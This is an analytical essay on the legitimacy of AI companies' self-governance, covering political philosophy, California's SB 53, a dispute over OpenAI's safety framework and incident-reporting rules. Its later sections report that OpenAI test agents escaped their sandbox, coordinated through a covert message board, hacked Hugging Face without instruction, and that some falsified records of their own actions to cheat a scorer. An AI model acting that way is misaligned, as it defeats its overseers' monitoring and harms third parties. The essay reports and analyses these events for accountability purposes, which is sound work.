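1. Power over other people is presumptively objectionable, even when whoever holds it means well. It exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, puts them in a hierarchy and takes decisions about their shared life out of their hands.
2. A very good purpose can outweigh these objections, but it does not remove them. To remove them, the right people have to use the power in the right way.
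3. Using it in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, means keeping within set limits, applying clear rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike and answering to somebody who can challenge the decisions.
4. Having the right to use it, which he calls proper authority, comes from democratic authorisation when the stakes are high and the power is used to govern.
5. People cannot have either of these without being able to tell that they have it.
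6. So governing power is legitimate and authorised only if a reasonably competent citizen can determine that it is, and those in power must be able to give the explanations that this requires.

(Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for how power is used. In the broader sense of the word, power needs both procedural legitimacy and authority.)

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. For procedural legitimacy, part of the case for this step is practical, because nobody can hold an official to a standard without finding out whether she met it. Lazar also thinks that relations of equality consist partly in how people understand them, so someone who cannot tell whether others are treating her as an equal does not yet have equality with them.

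For authority, Lazar compares authorisation with consent. Consent given in ignorance does little to make an act permissible. Consent also has to be public. If a woman lends her car to a friend while she is abroad and tells nobody, a neighbour who sees him driving off has good reason to stop him. And people need to know that their consent is still in force, so that they can withdraw it. He thinks the same applies to a population that authorises somebody to govern it.

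Lazar illustrates the point with a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. If she had real authority, her order would give you some reason to comply and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But you cannot tell her from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give her authority and failed.

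Now suppose that 100 residents who hate litter appoint themselves constables. They post their names and their rulebook online, explain the reason for every rule, wear badges and start handing out fines. They are far more open than the secret constables, and their rules may be excellent. But their openness only lets the other residents establish that nobody gave them the job. Together, the two cases show that publicity is necessary for authorisation but not sufficient.

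AI developers are closer to the self-appointed constables, although they have some legal backing. Lazar wants those who govern to provide an audit trail from each decision back to the public. Part of that trail exists for OpenAI's safety framework, because California's elected legislators required the company to have a framework and follow it. But the trail stops at OpenAI for the meaning of "High", and a resident of Kenya has no trail at all.

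Anthropic's constitution tells Claude that the company has the final say over Claude's oversight because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and disclaims any special wisdom. This is a reasonable explanation of why Claude should not choose another overseer, but it is a weaker answer to the public. The law also makes a carmaker responsible for its cars, so an injured pedestrian can sue the company, but that responsibility doesn't give the company any right to set the speed limit.

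Lazar's example of power without authorisation is online copyright enforcement. Governments left this to the big platforms, which can lose their legal immunity if they do not promptly remove pirated material. The platforms therefore remove too much, and in Lazar's view they are rewriting copyright law without permission. Explanations matter here because they show that the platforms lack the authority to do this. In the same way, a company that publishes its rules may be giving its critics the best evidence against its right to make them.

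### What counts as an adequate explanation

According to Lazar, citizens need to know which rules the company applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who made the decision. The company does not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, which even specialists barely understand. It also does not have to explain every decision, so long as it could explain any of them if asked.

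The Australian "Robodebt" scandal shows why citizens need to know which rule a system is really applying. An automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system estimated people's earnings by averaging their income, a method that, according to Lazar, had been deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s. Nobody could have learned about the averaging from the official rules on benefits.

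Lazar saw the same gap in an early version of Anthropic's constitution. He welcomed its publication, but added that the opacity of how Claude applied it "still leaves much to be desired". A published document can give the company's reasons for writing a rule, but it does not show that the model refused a particular request because of that rule. The refusal could also have come from a separate filter or an accident of training.

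One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has features that other uses of power often lack: researchers can test the treatment in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Safety frameworks mostly lack the first and last of these, because nobody can run a trial to see how often a safeguard prevents a mass-casualty attack, and a developer gains from a release in ways that the people at risk do not. So the medical case gives developers little excuse for leaving out their reasons.

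Another objection is that openness helps wrongdoers. Lazar accepts this and replies that the explanation is owed to the political community, whose elected representatives can receive it in private. An army, for example, should explain its targeting to the representatives of the people it defends, but not to the enemy. On this view, a company that submits its full framework to EU regulators in confidence might come closer to meeting the requirement than one that publishes a vague version. That depends on whether the regulators answer to elected representatives, and citizens would still have to rely on judgements they cannot check.

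Lazar doubts that users' agreement to a company's rules through its terms of service counts for much, because people often have no reasonable alternative and one person's consent cannot cover the effects on others. The second reason is decisive for catastrophic risk, because a user who clicks "I agree" cannot accept a risk of death on behalf of a stranger.

Lazar has some sympathy for companies, because he thinks that AI and other digital technologies badly need governing, that legislatures are slow, and that for the near future nobody else will govern these technologies if companies do not. He treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, so a company that publishes its rules and reasons has more legitimacy than one that governs in secret, and a real emergency might justify its acting without authorisation for a time. But by his account some of the objection would remain, and the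 company would have a reason to hand over the decision as soon as somebody with authority could make it.

### Eggleston's case against the publicity condition

Ben Eggleston thinks philosophers should give up the publicity condition as a test of moral theories. He distinguishes three versions of it. Under the mildest, a theory fails only if it could require everyone to stop believing in it. Under a stricter one, a theory fails if it could require even some people not to believe in it. Rawls's version also requires that people be able to acknowledge the theory openly to one another.

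Eggleston argues that even the mildest version of the condition is too demanding. Many theories rank some duty, such as the duty not to kill innocent people, above preserving belief in the theory itself. Under such a theory, a woman might be able to avoid killing an innocent person only by doing something that will cause everyone to stop believing the theory. The theory would then require an act that wipes out belief in it. Such a case is far-fetched, but the condition excludes any theory for which it is possible, including common-sense morality and Kant's theory. The only theories that pass are those that rank preserving belief in themselves above everything else, including people's lives, and Eggleston considers those unreasonable.

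He also argues that the condition begs the question. Teaching a theory is an act like any other, so requiring a theory to be fit for open teaching, whatever the consequences, assumes that utilitarianism is wrong.

The first argument does little to weaken publicity as a standard for companies. Eggleston is writing about moral theories, and his argument requires only a possible case. He allows that philosophers might formulate a useful version of the publicity standard for the actual world, which could compare theories by how much secrecy they need. Companies operate in the actual world, so a developer that wants to hide its reasons for a safeguard would have to show that publishing them would do serious harm now, not just that it might in an imaginary case.

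The charge of begging the question is stronger. It shows that publicity depends on a wider moral view, which not everyone has to accept. Rawls and Lazar both derive publicity from the idea that citizens are free and equal. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject that idea, and may think that a wise company should govern AI quietly if this would save more lives. Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) gives such a person a partial answer. Hooker judges moral rules largely by their consequences, yet holds that they must be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's conduct to others. Without this requirement, he points out, an act could be right even though other people ought to blame and punish the person who did it.

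### Brinkmann on legitimacy that cannot be seen

Matthias Brinkmann (2023) challenges the connection at the centre of Lazar's argument. In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, he argues that a power can be legitimate even if people of average ability cannot find out whether it is.

He first argues that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and that people sometimes cannot detect extreme injustice. His starting example is a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. Tutors criticise him a little more harshly than his classmates and help him a little less, and other students belittle him. The student drops out, and everybody, perhaps including him, concludes that he lacked the ability. The dean sees only a student who failed to meet high standards. Whole societies have been similarly blind to far worse injustices. It follows that a government can be illegitimate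 even when many of its citizens could not have known it.

His other argument is that the idea of legitimacy is there for people to criticise the existing order, but that order affects what they are able to notice. If power could be illegitimate only when ordinary people could see that it was, a regime that shaped its citizens' beliefs thoroughly enough would escape criticism.

Lazar can accept much of this. He claims that legitimate power must be recognisable as legitimate, which allows for illegitimate power that nobody recognises as illegitimate. He also asks citizens to judge how power is used and who holds it, and they can often do that even when they disagree about justice. Brinkmann imagines a radical feminist government that has the right to rule over sexists who cannot see that it does. Lazar could answer that the sexists can still find out whether the government won the election.

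But the two positions do conflict. Suppose two governments look the same to their citizens, but one is fair and the other secretly treats some people worse. The citizens of the fair government cannot know that it is fair, because everything they can see would look the same if it were not. Under Lazar's requirement, the fair government would then lack legitimacy because of an injustice it does not commit. Lazar might accept this, since he thinks people who do not know how others make decisions about them are exposed to risk even when the decisions are right. Brinkmann would say Lazar has confused being legitimate with being able to prove it. The same disagreement applies to the litter constables. Someone persuaded by Brinkmann could hold that the secret constable has authority, but that you cannot be blamed for ignoring her.

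For anyone judging a company, Brinkmann's student is the more useful example. A model might give slightly worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect. Each answer would look acceptable on its own, and the people affected would have nothing to compare it with. The pattern would show up only in tests or in statistics on a very large number of conversations. Reading the constitution or the Model Spec would not reveal it, however fully the reasons were given, because the company might sincerely intend to treat everyone alike and not know that its model gives some people worse advice.

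## Is the published rulebook clear, complete and followed?

No one can tell from a company's stated reasons whether its models treat people alike, but outsiders can examine its rules and compare them with what the company does. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offered a checklist for this in *The Morality of Law* (1964).

Fuller imagined a king called Rex who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex starts by deciding every dispute on the spot, and nobody can find a rule behind his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, and later announces rules only after people have acted. His next codes are unintelligible, contradict themselves, demand the impossible or change every day. When he finally produces a clear and stable code, his judgments do not follow it.

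Each failure corresponds to a requirement. Fuller held that a system failing completely on any one requirement is not a legal system, even a bad one. He counted the internal rules of clubs, churches and universities as law in this sense, so his checklist also fits a company's rules.

| Fuller's requirement | What it asks of a safety framework | What SB 53 contributes |
|---|---|---|
| General | The company decides by rules, not launch by launch | The framework must apply to the company's frontier models |
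| Public | The people affected can read the rules | The company must post the framework on its website, with some redactions |
| Prospective | The rule exists before the conduct it governs | The company may publish a change up to 30 days after making it |
| Clear | A reader can tell what the rule demands | Nothing |
| Consistent | No clause contradicts another | Nothing |
| Possible to follow | The company can do what the rule demands and can tell when it applies | Nothing |
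| Stable | The rules last long enough for people to rely on them | The company must justify material changes but may make them at any time |
| Matched by conduct | The company does what the text requires | A duty to comply, and a ban on misleading statements about compliance |

King Rex makes rules that his subjects have to obey, but a company with a safety framework writes the rules, has to obey them and judges whether it has done so, while the public can only watch. Because the company is the only one that has to obey, it is especially important that its conduct matches the text.

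### Why a well-made rulebook can still be unjust

Fuller called his requirements the internal morality of law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that they were only principles of efficiency. He wrote that poisoning has such principles too, since a skilled poisoner avoids poisons that make the victim vomit, but that nobody would call these the morality of poisoning. Joseph Raz later compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is a good quality in a knife whatever its owner intends.

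A company could announce that it will release any model it expects to kill fewer than 10,000 people. That rule would be public and clear, and the company could follow it exactly for years. Fuller's list gives no grounds for objecting to the number or to the company choosing it.

Fuller replied to Hart that a government ruling through published law in effect promises its citizens that these are the rules it will hold them to. People can then plan their lives, and the government respects them by keeping that promise. He also thought that regimes with evil aims rarely manage this, citing the secret and retroactive laws of Nazi Germany.

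The argument about planning applies only weakly to safety frameworks and much better to model-behaviour documents. Someone who learns exactly what OpenAI means by "High" capability can do almost nothing with that knowledge to protect herself. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can plan around the rules on whose instructions a model follows, and a user who knows what a chatbot will refuse can look for help elsewhere. Yet SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and lets them decide whether to publish behaviour documents. California's legislators had a reason for this, since mass death is far worse than an unexplained refusal, but the law requires companies to publish the rules that ordinary people can use least.

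### What SB 53 makes a company write down

SB 53 obliges a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. Five concern the danger itself. The company has to explain:

- how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- how it applies safeguards in light of those tests;
- how it reviews the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside assessors;
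- how it manages the risks of in-house use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The other five are about running the system. The company has to say how it draws on national and international standards, when it updates the framework, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it responds to critical safety incidents and how it makes sure its staff carry all this out.

The statute sets no minimum for any of these descriptions. On outside assessors, for example, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". On its face, that sentence allows OpenAI to consult nobody. The California Legislature declared that reporting had to be standardised and objective, but it let each developer define its own thresholds, so readers cannot easily compare companies' frameworks.

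SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to issue a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers already publish with most major models.

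Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than the open-ended redaction clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspection of the full text, and it requires only summaries of the risk assessments. Leaving an awkward result out of a summary apparently doesn't count as a redaction, so a company wouldn't have to justify the omission.

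The duty to comply is the most demanding part of the law. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty, even if it acted in good faith. The ban on misleading statements, by contrast, has an exception for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. So a company that honestly misreads its own framework might escape liability for saying that it complied but still be liable for the breach.

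In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go beyond disclosure and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The possible protection from competitors is a reason for lawmakers to set the minimum themselves rather than copy it from the largest company's current practice.

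### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to comply came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles, on how consistently it could exploit real flaws in web applications, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. It succeeded in 12 of 15 network scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It passed all three tests, while earlier models had each failed at least one. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating, so it applied the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'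 for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The rating made the Preparedness Framework's clause on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use relevant. The framework has a table that lists the dangers of each capability level beside the safeguards. One listed danger is that a model could evade OpenAI's monitoring, or escape the closed environments that contain it, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. But OpenAI wrote there that this danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

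The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the "High" rating alone triggered the clause and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI had already written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

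If the Midas Project was right about the clause, there was little factual dispute left. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time. The company conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks call for.

The wording partly supports each side. The safeguard entry begins with "Require" and already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy as a second condition, that was the obvious place to put it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But the framework is supposed to match safeguards to particular dangers, and the only danger in that row that concerns a model escaping OpenAI's control involves long-range autonomy.

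A separate entry on long-range autonomy makes things less clear. It lists, as a "potential response", that OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has "High" capability in any tracked area. OpenAI was already treating several models as "High" in biology, so either it owed a report for each of those too, or the entry covers only models that have long-range autonomy. The second interpretation fits OpenAI's account of what it meant, but readers have to infer it.

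Under OpenAI's reading, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It used substitutes, including a benchmark of command-line tasks, and a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks by the security firm Irregular. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it still making new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that its results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

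OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not reliably measure that ability. The difference would be defensible if the substitute tests had given a clear answer, but OpenAI said it had no settled threshold for judging them.

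According to the Midas Project, the rule was clear enough and OpenAI did not follow it. Failing to follow one's own published rule is Rex's final failure, and SB 53 penalises it directly.

On OpenAI's reading, the company followed its framework, but the framework was unclear, because for almost ten months the published text did not state the rule the company says it had in mind. People learned of the narrower rule on the day OpenAI relied on it, so the company failed to lay it down in advance. And because OpenAI could not properly measure the condition that triggers the rule, neither the company nor anyone else could be confident about when it applied. The Midas Project made a modest version of this complaint, that OpenAI should at least have clarified the clause before the release.

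Anyone deciding the case would also have to choose how to resolve the ambiguity. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. OpenAI is both the author of the clause and the potential defendant. Interpreting the clause against OpenAI seems fairer, because OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity at any time and the people at risk could not. Giving companies the benefit of the doubt would also reward loose drafting.

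Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" given how low a floor SB 53 sets, since each company chooses its own plan.

### What has happened since

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement decision appears to have become public by early December 2026, so nobody outside the office knows which reading the state accepts, or whether it has taken a view.

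OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, but the April 2025 version still applied in September, when OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". In the meantime, it had released other models that it treated as "High". Its system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March and GPT-5.5 in April again included a section on misalignment and internal deployment.

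Meanwhile, the clause lost some of its legal importance. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under SB 53, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer document does not contain the disputed clause. If OpenAI broke the clause today, the duty to comply would probably not apply, although a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be unlawful.

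A watchdog would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the replacement, because its commitments are less specific. Its middle tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the old definition of "High", but OpenAI no longer attaches particular safeguards to particular tiers. Instead, it promises "appropriate" measures that bring risk down to "acceptable levels". Most of the tiers for loss of control are "exploratory".

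A company may have good reasons to write vague rules, since methods change quickly and a fixed safeguard can become obsolete. SB 53 adds another reason by penalising a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will advise vagueness. In Fuller's terms, the law rewards companies when their conduct matches their rules, and the easiest way to achieve that is to make the rules less clear.

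In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during testing, not in everyday internal use, and it does not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But the disputed clause is about the danger of models defeating the company's containment, as these two did.

In August OpenAI said that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training and evaluation run in which a model could use tools. It now requires such monitoring for models at or above a certain capability. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing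 power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, again describes the company's approach to internal deployment as testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour. These commitments are more specific than anything in the safety mitigations section of the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI made them in blog posts.

### How developers compare

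Since the law does not penalise vagueness, much of the pressure for clear and full disclosure comes from outside groups that grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has reviewers grade developers from A+ to F. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The two areas most relevant to the published rulebook are the quality of the safety framework and how much information the company shares.

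| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | D- |

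Seven of the nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on the framework itself. Meta scored lower, and xAI's two grades were the same. The gap is widest among the highest-graded companies, which tell the public a fair amount about arrangements the reviewers consider mediocre. This is roughly what one would expect from a law that requires disclosure but sets no standard for its content. However, the index also covers companies outside California's reach, and the grades depend on the reviewers' judgement of what a good framework looks like.

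The overall trend is slightly downward, with four companies falling between the two editions and one rising. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This finding bears on Fuller's demand for stability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also noted that Mistral, the leading European developer, came last even though the EU leads on AI regulation.

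The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. aicatnews' summary, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives an average score of 40, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom. The 2024 average was 58.

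Part of that fall comes from changes in the method. The researchers added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and included four companies for the first time, two of which came last. Seven companies submitted their own reports, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, while the researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that helps to write its report can point the researchers to information they would otherwise miss. So the drop from 58 to 40 is weak evidence that any given company became more secretive, though it does show that the industry falls well short of the researchers' current standard.

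Disclosure about what happens after a model's release is also patchy. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that 13 providers had made uneven progress in publicly documenting the effects of their models. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit's researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and looked at practices such as sharing data on how people use the models and reporting incidents and violations of company policy. Partnership on AI also objected that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to disclose information privately, which it argued cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

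## Do incident reports tell the public what went wrong?

People can learn from a published rule what a company has promised, but to judge the promise they also need to know what happened afterwards. A framework for containing dangerous models, for example, doesn't show whether a model has escaped. Incident reports could provide that information. California's legislators declared in SB 53 that mandatory reporting was necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. But the law's incident provisions send the reports to a state office and exempt them from public-records requests, which is the kind of private disclosure that Partnership on AI objected to.

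### What developers must report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a plain-text copy of the law, sets out four kinds of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same list.

1. **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
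2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
3. **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

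Stolen weights and loss of control become reportable once one person is injured. Under the statute, catastrophic harm is reportable only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the deception category can cover a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

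According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed some of the bill's incident categories to incidents that result in harm, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. The state now receives only confidential summaries of those assessments.

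A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains little time by debating whether the event counts as one. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls this deadline a marked departure from California's law. Illinois will also allow 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

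The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. The report doesn't have to cover the cause, the safeguards that failed or how long the company took to notice, which a reader would need to know to compare the incident with the company's framework.

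The public cannot see the incident reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review each report. The office or the attorney general may then share it with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. New York's summaries begin a year later. Brookings estimated that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, so any description detailed enough to be useful would probably identify the company. This gives the office a reason to leave the detail out.

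### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first big test of these provisions was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working alone on a task, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Many had tasks they could not solve by the permitted method.

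Some agents found a way to leave messages for others in an internal software service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

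OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions | A team inside OpenAI, by late May |
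| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload the internal service, then rebuilds the service and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team, which does not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
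| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents, then tells Hugging Face and the public | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish detailed accounts | The public |

### Why the state did not require a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the incident with the statutory list within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Under that category, a developer must report an incident only if it meets all three conditions.

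One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, because the agents might just have tried everything they could to solve the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% managed to falsify some entries, though every case the investigators noticed was a small trial. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a person, so a company lawyer could argue that they were cheating on a test and not targeting OpenAI's controls. But the records they falsified were OpenAI's own, and anyone monitoring the agents would have relied on them.

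The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, whereas OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking of a set target. The exclusion would therefore not cover a model that deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls during that evaluation.

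The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered the break-in too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developer's control or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and these agents did both, though the harm was not on the required scale. The word "demonstrates" could also cover an event that reveals a risk nobody had appreciated, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

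The state took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it traced the attack to its agents, California's 15-day reporting deadline was 4 August. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records, the public evidence that bears most directly on the deception category, 16 days after the hearing. The office may have had private information, since OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

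Arnold and Llerena identify a flaw in the design that would remain even if Snow was right. A developer must report an incident only once it can say that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, but the purpose of a report is to find out such things. The developer also makes that judgement first. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's reading of its own clause determined whether it owed extra safeguards. Under the statute, a company's reading of the law determines whether the state learns of a failure, unless someone else reports it.

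### How the public found out

The public depended on three accounts that no law required anyone to publish. The victim, Hugging Face, published the first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, and guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one without any. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

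OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, faster than any of the three state laws would have required. OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and kept adding to them. On 28 July it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. But the original post omitted the message board and the warnings in May and June. It also attributed the break-in to a search for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Anyone who stopped reading in July would have thought that the company's security team had caught a sudden escape, and would not have known that some staff had seen related behaviour two months earlier.

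Three people from outside OpenAI wrote the third account: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' reasoning and actions, and they spoke to nine of its researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. They called the arrangement an excellent precedent for investigations of this kind, and it did produce findings that embarrassed the company.

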